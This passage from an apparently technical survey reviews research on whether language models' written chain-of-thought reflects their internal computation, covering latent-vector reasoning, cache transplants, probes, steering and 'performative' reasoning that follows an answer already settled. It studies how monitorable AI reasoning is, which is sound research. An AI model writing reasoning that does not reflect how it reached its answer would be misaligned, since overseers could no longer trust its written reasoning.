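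Depth increases much more if lower layers can read what higher layers computed at earlier positions. One proposed looped transformer allows this by sharing its cache between repeats, and its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. The same is true of Fan and colleagues' variant.

### Feeding vectors back in place of tokens

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues presented in 2024 while working with Meta, removes the token from the loop. During its reasoning, the next input is the final vector itself instead of the embedding of a sampled token $w$:

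$$\text{ordinary: } x_{t+1}^{0} = \text{embedding}(w), \qquad \text{Coconut: } x_{t+1}^{0} = x_t^{L}$$

The three-layer toy model could now solve the locker problem without writing "8". It would compute 8 in its top layer, feed the vector back into its bottom layer and continue from there. If the fed-back vectors don't count as readable, each one adds a full pass to the opaque depth, so a thousand of them make the opaque depth about a thousand times that of a single pass.

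CODI (Shen et al., 2025) trains one model in two modes. In teacher mode, the model writes its steps as text, and in student mode, it produces a fixed number of vectors and then the answer. Training pushes the student's internal states just before the answer towards the teacher's, so the student learns to reach similar states without writing the steps.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model with six vectors on chains of arithmetic to examine what it does with those vectors. Each step multiplies the current value by the next input, adds one, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, so the intermediate value is 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

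The logit lens found the intermediate value at all six vectors. To test whether the model used this value, Liang and Pan paired problems with the same last input but different intermediate values. They then replaced one problem's residual stream at one position with its partner's.

| Position of the swap | Answer changed | Answer became the partner's |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the first vector | 98.7% | 90.1% |
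| First vector | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Second vector | 91.0% | 71.5% |

Swapping the fifth vector produced the partner's answer in only 0.5% of cases, and swapping the sixth never did. The value could still be read from both vectors, but they no longer determined the answer.

The marker comes at the end of the prompt, before the model has fed anything back. A swap there has the largest effect, so the model evidently worked out the intermediate value in its first pass. These short problems show that the model stores and uses a result it hasn't written down, but they don't show that feeding vectors back gave it the depth to compute one.

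Longer chains should need that depth. But when a chain had four or more steps after the first input, Liang and Pan could reliably find only the last one or two intermediate values. The same was true of a chain of 31 steps, even when they gave the model 20 vectors.

The arithmetic allows a shortcut because the answer depends mainly on the last few inputs. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, which erases most of the information about earlier values. About 59% of the possible inputs share a factor with 50 and erase some information in this way. When Liang and Pan divided by 41 instead, a prime number, no information was lost. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and the late intermediate values could no longer be read. The architecture allows a long chain of unwritten steps, but this small model did not learn to carry one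 out.

### Which cached states carry the answer

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, used cache transplants to find where models of this type store their results. In one problem, Alice has seven red and eight blue balls and gives away two red ones, which leaves 13 balls. In the donor problem, 11 red balls remain after the gift. If a transplant carries over only that number, the answer should change to 11 + 8 = 19. Ding and colleagues checked whether the model then preferred 19 among a fixed set of candidate answers.

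In their main model, a CODI version of GPT-2, transplanting the values cached at the six vectors changed the answer almost every time. Transplanting values from only two of the twelve layers changed it in 88% to 91% of cases. The last vector's values alone changed it in only 20% of cases, while those of three or more vectors changed it in at least 98%. Transplanting the keys alone had little effect, so the answer depended on the content stored at those positions and not on how attention was directed to them.

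The CODI method doesn't always produce that pattern. Ding and colleagues trained three more models in the CODI style, starting from different random weights. All three solved the problems well, but transplanting the same two layers changed the answer in only 5% to 14% of cases. Transplanting the whole cache still worked in about 87% to 91% of cases, so the information was there but spread differently.

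In models with eight billion parameters, the vectors carried none of the answer. Transplanting the prompt's cached states changed the answer in essentially every case, while transplanting those of the vectors never did. The prompt's states were already sufficient for the answer before the model produced its first vector. The larger model either solves these short problems while it reads the prompt or goes back to the prompt when it answers. Either way, it seems to make little use of the extra depth the vectors offer.

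### DiffusionGemma

In 2026 Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, a much larger model that passes vectors between its steps. It is based on the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and writes text in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts each block with random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Every position in a block can read every other, including later ones.

The model passes the current tokens from one revision to the next, along with a weighted average of token embeddings for each position. The weights are the predicted probabilities, so if the model gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, the average is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "dog".

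Engels and colleagues calculated the opaque serial depth in two ways. If people can't read what passes between revisions, the longest chain runs through all 48 revisions and the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the chain ends at each revision and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's. The higher bound is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions. The depth may then be about a third as large, which is still nearly ten times Gemma's.

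To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers limited what the vectors could carry. When each vector kept information only about tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. In 800 conversations, more than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position, even in the first revisions. The vectors therefore seem to carry mostly drafts of the text, which supports the lower figure for this model. The remaining tokens could still hold information that a reader would miss.

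Reading the drafts can also be necessary. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In successful runs, the model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 didn't appear in the finished text.

Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as having high depth. The vectors fail their second condition because a blend of "cat" and "dog" is not a token and corresponds to nothing in ordinary text. They accept that researchers can often interpret the vectors today, but doubt that this will work as well in larger models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more lenient towards such blends in ordinary language models, as long as the training stays the same, because the blends still consist of tokens with familiar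 meanings. Engels and colleagues limit their conclusion to DiffusionGemma and warn that different training, such as a lot of reinforcement learning on final answers, could make a similar model's vectors much harder to read.

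## Which parts of the written reasoning do later tokens use?

A calculation that needs more layers than a model has can continue only if the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back. Writing useful steps therefore helps the model, but later computation may not use the steps a reader would expect. One way to check is to change one written number and see whether the rest changes as the calculation requires, which is the same test that separates the two Catalan programs with identical output.

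### Changing one number

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model they trained on two tasks. One was long multiplication, with every digit and carry written out. The other was finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The model solves the grid task by writing, for each cell, the largest sum of any path to that cell. If a cell contains 61 and the sums written for the cells above and to the left are 20 and 56, it adds 61 to 56 and writes 117. Both tasks need the written steps. Without them, the model struggled to multiply two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

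Zhu and colleagues replaced one number in a written solution with a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted a success only if the final answer was the one the method gives when continued from the altered number. The model succeeded in 7,383 of 9,999 multiplications (74%), and more often on the grids. In one case it was multiplying 8,493 by 7, which is 59,451. After they changed one carry from 2 to 4, it wrote 59,471.

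About half of the 2,616 failures came from shortcuts. In one such failure, the model had to multiply 7,967 by 1,000 as part of a longer problem. It wrote out each digit times 1 with its carry, as it had learned to do. When the experimenters changed a carry from 0 to 9, the next digit changed but the product did not, apparently because the model had copied 7,967 from the question. Most of the other failures were errors in adding the partial products or assembling them from their digits.

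The words around the numbers mattered little. Zhu and colleagues trained another version of the model on multiplications without words such as "digit" and "carry", so that "7\*2=14, digit 4, carry 1" became "7\*2 4 1". This version did about as well as the original, and sometimes better.

They also replaced the digits with vectors. For each small multiplication, the model produced one vector of 20 numbers. Ten places encoded the digit and ten encoded the carry, with a single 1 in each group and zeros elsewhere. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed. In the grid task, where one vector had to store a total of up to five digits, accuracy fell by nine points on four-by-five grids. The experimenters designed this code, so it is closer to an enlarged vocabulary than to the free-form vectors in Coconut.

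When neighbouring vectors were merged in five-by-five grids, the model still got totals of one or two digits right, but its accuracy on larger ones fell to nearly zero. Some totals no longer appeared after merging, and the model had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding between one vector and the next, instead of one. The vectors had enough room for the larger totals, so the likely obstacle is how much the model can compute before it writes the next value.

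These results all come from a small model trained on tens of thousands of solutions in one fixed format. They show that a transformer can use written numbers much as a program uses variables, but general-purpose models write their reasoning in looser prose, where it is harder to say how a change to the text should affect what follows.

### Which sentences change the outcome

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied written reasoning one sentence at a time. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For each of ten competition problems, they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, averaging 144 sentences. Another language model labelled every sentence by its function. About a third were calculations, a fifth recalled facts, 16% stated plans and 14% expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step.

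To measure how much a sentence matters, they had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the runs from before it, the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in place of the original $S_i$. They kept only the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning, then compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

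Here $A$ is the answer with the original sentence and $A'$ is the answer without it. The measure is zero if $A$ and $A'$ have the same distribution. If a problem has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% of the time without it, the importance is about 0.38.

Plans and expressions of doubt scored higher on this measure than calculations and recalled facts. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model writes a plan to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching 19 rises sharply. When it writes something else at that point, such as "The first digit is 6, which in binary is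 0110", it may well get the wrong answer.

Calculations scored highest on a different measure, in which Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Accuracy after sentence 13 was zero, presumably because the model had chosen a good method but hadn't yet carried it out, so this measure misses that sentence's importance.

The model may still use calculations that score low in the resampling test. Once it has settled on a plan, it tends to write the same calculation every time, so few runs contain a different one. Zhu and colleagues put wrong numbers into the text, which resampling seldom does. Resampling mainly shows where the reasoning could have gone another way.

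It also changes all the text that follows, so it can't show which sentences the later tokens use. To find this out, Bogdan and colleagues left the text unchanged, blocked all attention to one sentence from every later token, and measured how much the model's predictions for those tokens changed. In the same example, blocking the sentence where the model decides to check its answer of 20 strongly affected the predictions for two much later sentences, one where it notes that the new result is 19 and one where it suggests that leading zeros don't count.

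The results of blocking and resampling agreed loosely in 19 of the 20 chains of thought, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking a whole sentence also puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training, so part of the effect may be general disruption.

### Attention heads that return to particular sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, directed most of this attention to a handful of sentences. Heads that did this on one half of the problems tended to do it on the other half too (a correlation of 0.67), and they often attended to the same sentences. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little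 to calculations.

To see whether the model needs these heads, they switched some of them off and compared the result with switching off other heads in the same layers. The model normally solved 64.1% of a set of 32 problems. It solved 27.7% without the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads, and 37.3% without 512 other heads. The difference between the last two results is statistically significant but not large, and switching off 128 heads of either kind had no clear effect. A sentence's position also influences how much attention it gets, because sentences near the end share attention with more sentences but are closer to everything that follows them.

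The final answer also draws on the reasoning through particular attention heads. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. These models write their reasoning first, then a full solution for the user. The solution's tokens gave a substantial share of their attention to the reasoning, but more to each other. The heads that attended most to the reasoning were mostly in the middle layers. As the model wrote its solution, the attention of several of these heads moved through the reasoning from start to finish, often pausing near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had begun to check its work or try another method.

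*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a simpler case called an iteration head. When a model counts through a loop, this head attends to "Step 4" while the model writes "Step 5".

### Why a large attention weight does not prove use

Each position contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value vector to an attention head's output. If the values were single numbers, a position with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1 would contribute 0.08, while a position with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5 would contribute 1, so the position with the smaller weight would have the larger effect. Later layers may also not use what a head adds to the residual stream, or may cancel it. Even when they use it, the vector at a position may carry information from other positions, as with the punctuation marks where Llama-3.1-8B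 stored its decision about an order.

Some attention has little to do with content. All three models that Zhang and colleagues studied gave a noticeable share of their attention to the start-of-text marker, which is common in transformers. In the lowest layer of the Llama model, one head gave a lot of attention to the reasoning but spread it almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions. Because the reasoning is long, even a head that doesn't favor particular tokens gives it a large total amount of attention.

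Zhang and colleagues used patching to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They used pairs of questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The models wrote their reasoning, and the researchers adjusted its closing phrase so that the two texts lined up. At the token where the choice appears in the reasoning, they then copied the residual stream from one run into the other. This shifted the preference between 5 and 6 by up to about half the difference between the two runs. In higher layers, the effect faded at that token and appeared at the tokens just before the answer, so the middle layers probably carry the choice from that token to the later ones.

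However, the patched token is the conclusion of the reasoning. The experiment shows that the answer depends on a conclusion the model has just written, but it doesn't test whether the answer also depends on the steps leading to that conclusion.

### How much of the cache a model can lose

Methods that save memory by discarding cached states offer another test. If deleting a position's keys and values doesn't lower accuracy, the model didn't need to read that position again. Many of these methods use attention weights to choose which positions to keep, so they also test how well those weights predict which positions the model will need.

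Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, ranked the reasoning tokens by the attention they received from the finished answer. They then had the model answer using only the question and the top 30% of the reasoning tokens. It did almost as well as with the full reasoning, and much better than with a random selection of tokens. The reasoning usually states the answer near the end, so the top 30% probably included it.

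A practical method has to choose which tokens to keep while the model is still reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained a small network to predict how much attention each token would later get from the answer. Their software keeps the question, the most recent 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and the older reasoning tokens with the highest predicted attention. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics and science questions for two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

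| Older reasoning tokens in the cache | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All (full cache) | 61.6% | 65.5% |
| Highest predictions | 61.9% | 65.3% |
| None | 59.6% | 63.5% |
| Random selection | 42.2% | 61.9% |
| Lowest predictions | 39.8% | 57.6% |

Removing all the older reasoning lowered accuracy by only about two points. Keeping the wrong parts was worse than keeping none, and in the Llama model it lowered accuracy to 39.8%, the same as deleting the question. Guo and colleagues conclude that redundant tokens are harmful. These tokens may draw attention away from the positions that matter, though the accuracy figures alone can't show this.

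With a smaller cache, recent text is no longer enough. The Llama model solved about 70% of school mathematics problems both with its full cache and with 128 positions chosen by recent attention. Liu and colleagues tested a method that keeps only the first few tokens and the latest ones. With this method, the model solved 6% of the problems when it kept 128 positions and 56% when it kept 512. Keeping a few well-chosen distant positions can therefore make up for dropping nearly all the others.

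Choosing which tokens to keep is difficult because a token can go unread for a long time and then matter again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LazyEviction*, measured the longest time each token went with little or no attention before receiving more. In solutions of up to 8,000 tokens, this gap was 175 steps or more for about a fifth of tokens. Tokens that came back into use included conditions from the problem and intermediate results. A Llama model solved 74.7% of school mathematics problems with its full cache. With half the cache, it solved 72.7% using a method that takes these gaps into account and 39.9% using an existing method that goes by when each token last received attention. On harder problems, the two methods differed by only about two points.

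Discarding too much of the cache can make a model's output incoherent. In *KV-Rescue* (Cheong, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 84.0% of a set of competition problems with its full cache, but 52.8% when it could keep only 64 selected positions and the latest 128. Some solutions turned into strings of unrelated symbols, and others repeated a single word until they reached the length limit. In both conditions, the model wrote eight candidates for each step and a separate scoring model picked the best. The extra candidates couldn't make up the loss because they all came from the same damaged cache.

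Cheong and colleagues then added a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could read the whole text. Both models generated candidates for each step, and the scoring model selected among them. Accuracy rose to 81.8%, and the small model supplied about a third of the steps. The small model computes its own states from the tokens and has no access to the large model's cache. Its contributions must therefore have come from the question, the written reasoning, or its own knowledge. In this case, most of what the large model had lost seems to have been available in the text.

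None of these methods can show that a discarded position was never useful. Later positions read it while it was still in the cache, and their states may retain information from it, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with replaced records. Bogdan and colleagues' test is stricter in this respect. They hid a sentence from every later token, so later states could store nothing from it except what later words repeated.

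Some models have a similar restriction built in. In Gemma 3 1B, 22 of the 26 layers can attend only to the nearest 512 tokens, so the model can directly read a step written 3,000 tokens ago only in the other four, however relevant it is. The restricted layers can still pass the step's content along in stages, but each stage covers at most 511 positions and takes one layer. Such a model has learned to work within these limits, unlike the models in the cache experiments.

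### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Researchers without access to a model's internal states can still edit its reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with the same 175-billion-parameter model they tested with dots. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

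The results varied greatly between tasks. On algebra word problems, cutting the reasoning short changed the answer about 44% of the time and inserting a mistake changed it 52% of the time, averaged over edit positions. On easy science questions, the figures were 2% and 7%. Sensitivity to edits was not closely related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers were more sensitive to edits than on any other task except algebra.

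Editing a word in the written reasoning can also alter the cached states at every later position. If the model then rewrites the rest, the later words change too. So when the answer changes, a text edit alone can't show whether it depended on the edited word itself, on states computed after it, or on the new text. Li separated some of these effects by replacing only the cached states of an order's status. Llama-3.1-8B's decision stayed the same until the later states were changed as well.

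An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have settled on it before the cut, noticed the mistake and corrected it, or worked the answer out again from the question, which is still in the prompt. Pan and colleagues report that a Llama-2 model worked directly from the question to the answer while also following its written steps. Damaging a step might not change such a model's answer, even though the model normally uses that step.

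In a third test, Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model then wrote the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks. This is good evidence that the model had not hidden useful information in its exact choice of words. It is much weaker evidence against unwritten computation, because the original model could still see the question as it read the reworded sentences and could compute new results at their positions. The restarts in *MEMENTO* instead kept the words and removed the material from which the model had computed the states.

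Sensitivity to edits also doesn't show that the model uses words in their ordinary sense. The Catalan program that adds 10 to everything writes 24 for 14. If someone changes the 24 to 25, the next number it writes changes from 52 to 54, as its hidden calculation requires. The program would pass Zhu and colleagues' test if the experimenter knew the code, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would misread them. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent knowledge of how their model reached its answers, so they could not check whether their tests measured faithfulness.

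## Is the answer settled internally before the text reaches it?

If editing the written reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may have settled on it before writing anything. To check, researchers have looked for the answer in the model's internal states. Finding it early can mean several things. The answer is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the states at that early point. The model is *committed* to the answer if the text still to come is unlikely to change it. The decoded state *causes* the answer if changing that state changes the final answer.

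### Yes or no before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism (for example, someone at the battle of Iwo Jima talking into an iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

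Cox and colleagues ended the prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and saved the residual-stream vector at the colon. From 500 training questions per task, they averaged the vectors that led to a "yes" and, separately, those that led to a "no". They used the difference between the two averages as the probe, scoring each new question by how closely its vector pointed in that direction. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so guessing would give 0.5.

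| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social judgements | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was weakest on logic, where written reasoning helped most. Across all five models, AUC was at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social judgements but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic.

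Even where the probe was almost perfect, the models' answers were not fixed. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained an error implying the opposite answer, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms.

### Steering towards the wrong answer

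To test for causation, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the other answer by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream in one layer, at every position after the prompt. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the probe's direction.

Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering along random directions in every combination of model and task. Random steering also had a considerable effect, and as it grew stronger, the share of answers it changed levelled off at around 50%, as it would if the model were guessing. The gap between the two was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random steering disturbed these larger models less.

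The steered models often wrote reasoning that matched the new answer. Without steering, one model gave a true premise about Lionel Messi and correctly judged a sentence about him implausible. With steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were.

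Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning behind 200 of the changed answers. In 47 cases, a false premise supported the conclusion, as in the Messi example. In another 40, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow, as in the limes example, and 108 had both faults. Cox and colleagues argue that the well-formed false arguments are evidence against a general breakdown of reasoning. That is fair for those cases, but more than half of the sample was incoherent, and incoherent cases became more common as the steering got stronger.

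The steering also stayed on while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". The limes example is consistent with either explanation. Cox and colleagues suggest switching the steering off before the final answer to separate the two effects. Without that test, the experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the state at the colon normally decides it.

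They repeated the tests on GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering changed barely more answers than random directions did. So in this model, an answer could be decoded from the state before the reasoning, but steering along the same direction had no clear effect on the answer.

### A probe, a forced answer and a reader

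Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole chain of thought in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At each step they tried to predict the model's final choice among four options in three ways:

- A probe read the internal states. Probes on single positions did little better than chance, so Boppana and colleagues trained one that takes a weighted average over all positions so far.
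- They cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it pointed to, or "N/A" if it pointed to none.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader needed much more text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together.

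Boppana and colleagues summarize the contrast by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise. A value near zero means the states and the text become informative at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with values of 0.435 and 0.227.

When DeepSeek-R1 was given an MMLU question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option over 90% confidence as soon as the model had read the question. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, which suggests a show put on for an audience, but the measurements don't establish that. The reader was also instructed to wait until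 the text indicated an answer, even if it could have worked one out itself.

The probe's confidence usually reflected the final answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux once the probe reached 95% confidence, and taking the probe's choice as the answer, kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider or that they have made a mistake. Boppana and colleagues tested whether such remarks accompany real changes in the model's internal states. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Such remarks, including sudden realizations, appeared in 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% of the steps in the others. Actual backtracking was rare in both groups, at 0.1% and 0.3%. The figures show that the remarks were about twice as common in responses where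 the probe was less confident. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's predictions.

The timing of written reconsiderations relative to shifts in the probe's prediction was inconsistent. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common just after a shift as at other times. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the shift. These patterns changed with the length of the window and the size of shift the researchers counted, so they don't settle whether the written doubt follows the internal change or helps cause it.

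### Confident guesses and imminent words

A forced answer shows what the model would write if it had to stop reasoning at that point, but the model might answer differently after more reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence to find the point where the answer stops changing. They used three reasoning models and left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning.

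In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition problems, confidence in the final answer usually jumped after a single sentence. This rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the jump, the model often gave a different answer with high confidence and later dropped it. Solutions with such temporary answers were longer, at 688 tokens compared with 306 for the others.

After the jump, the answer rarely changed, although the model often wrote further checks and doubts about it. Scalena and colleagues tested this by changing numbers in the reasoning by up to five. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump and left out the text after it, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after the jump. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

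They call the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer. But in the second condition, the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning, and 28% of its answers changed when half of the later numbers were altered. The later text can evidently still change an answer, even if it seldom does when nobody alters it.

A probe for the final answer may also be detecting the option the model is about to name, because the vector just before a name has to make that name likely, whether or not it will be the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the upcoming name from the final answer with a synthetic task in which the reasoning mentions several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same vectors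 to find the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Probe accuracy for the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and reached 85.7% one token before.

On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Han and colleagues found the opposite. Using a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, they could decode Qwen3-8B's final answer much more accurately than the next option it would mention. Even before the reasoning had mentioned any option, the probe was 40 points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. Words the model is about to write therefore can't explain why its answers can be decoded early on MMLU. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task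 and the type of probe together, so it's unclear which change reversed the result. They tried to vary them separately, but the attempt failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

Within the synthetic reasoning, they also replaced the whole vector just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with the vector from just before it named another. This changed the next name in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without a swap. So a state can strongly control the next word while having almost no effect on the final answer.

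### Sums that wait for the text

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found no sign of an early answer in controlled arithmetic problems. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and every value is a single digit. Three worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write out the steps, and it solves nearly every problem. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each variable, layer and position, and kept the sums in the test problems out of the training data.

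Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, even the best probe identified the final answer, A, only 17.9% of the time, and B 50.5% of the time. During the reasoning, the probes became almost perfect, first for B and then for A, in each case a few tokens before the model wrote the value. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, behaved much the same way.

Some problems included a variable that the answer didn't depend on. Its value could not be read reliably from the model's internal states at any position, which suggests that the model computes mainly what it needs. Kudo and colleagues also patched internal states from one problem into another. This could change the final answer only when they patched states in the written reasoning, particularly late in it, and not when they patched states in the question.

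They conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation. That conclusion is well supported for their setting, but the worked examples prescribed every step, so the text and the computation were unusually likely to match.

### What separates the cases

Task difficulty is the leading explanation. If a model can reach the answer in one pass over the question, a probe can find it before the reasoning starts. Otherwise, the model has to write out intermediate results first. This fits the probes' weak performance on logic in Cox and colleagues' study and the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond in Boppana and colleagues' study. It also fits Boppana and colleagues' results on smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, which find the same MMLU questions harder. The probe's early accuracy on those questions was higher in larger models and near chance in the smallest.

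In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 tasks using a single method. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than guessing. When they counted digit by digit in writing, the accuracy of a probe for the answer stayed near 50% until they had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier tasks, the probe picked up a rough signal early but became reliable only near the end. Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a guess based on familiar patterns rather than the result of planned steps.

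Scalena and colleagues gave each of their models the same four sets of problems and found that the model family had a stronger effect than the task on when the answer settled. Google's Gemma 4 typically settled on its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS 20B took 43% to 68%. A model that usually checks its work at length will seem to settle early, because more text follows the step that decides the answer.

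Difficulty also can't fully explain Kudo and colleagues' results. Qwen2.5-7B works out 2 + 3 in a single pass when it has to write the result. It could presumably do the same while reading the question, yet the probe found the sum at that point only half the time. Perhaps the model delays the calculation because the worked examples show that it can do it later. Or the sum may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. A yes-or-no judgement may also be easier to read early than an exact digit, since a rough signal that something is odd can be enough. In Cox and colleagues' study, one of the words closest to the anachronism probe was "impossible".

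### Why a model would compute something early

A model learns to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why its states should contain anything about text further ahead. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something to help with a later prediction even though it doesn't help with the current one. This uses capacity that could have improved the current prediction. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, what the model computes for the current prediction also happens to be useful later, so the preparation takes no extra capacity.

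Both are possible because of how training works. Write $\ell_j$ for the error in the prediction at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ for the model's weights as used at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, so each training step adds up their effects on the errors at the current and all later positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \;+\; \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

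The first sum improves each position's own prediction. The second rewards computation at position $i$ for helping later positions, and only this part can train a model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues trained ordinary models with both sums and "myopic" models with only the first. Myopic models can still read earlier states, but training never adjusts those states to help later positions. If ordinary models do better, the difference measures the benefit of pre-caching.

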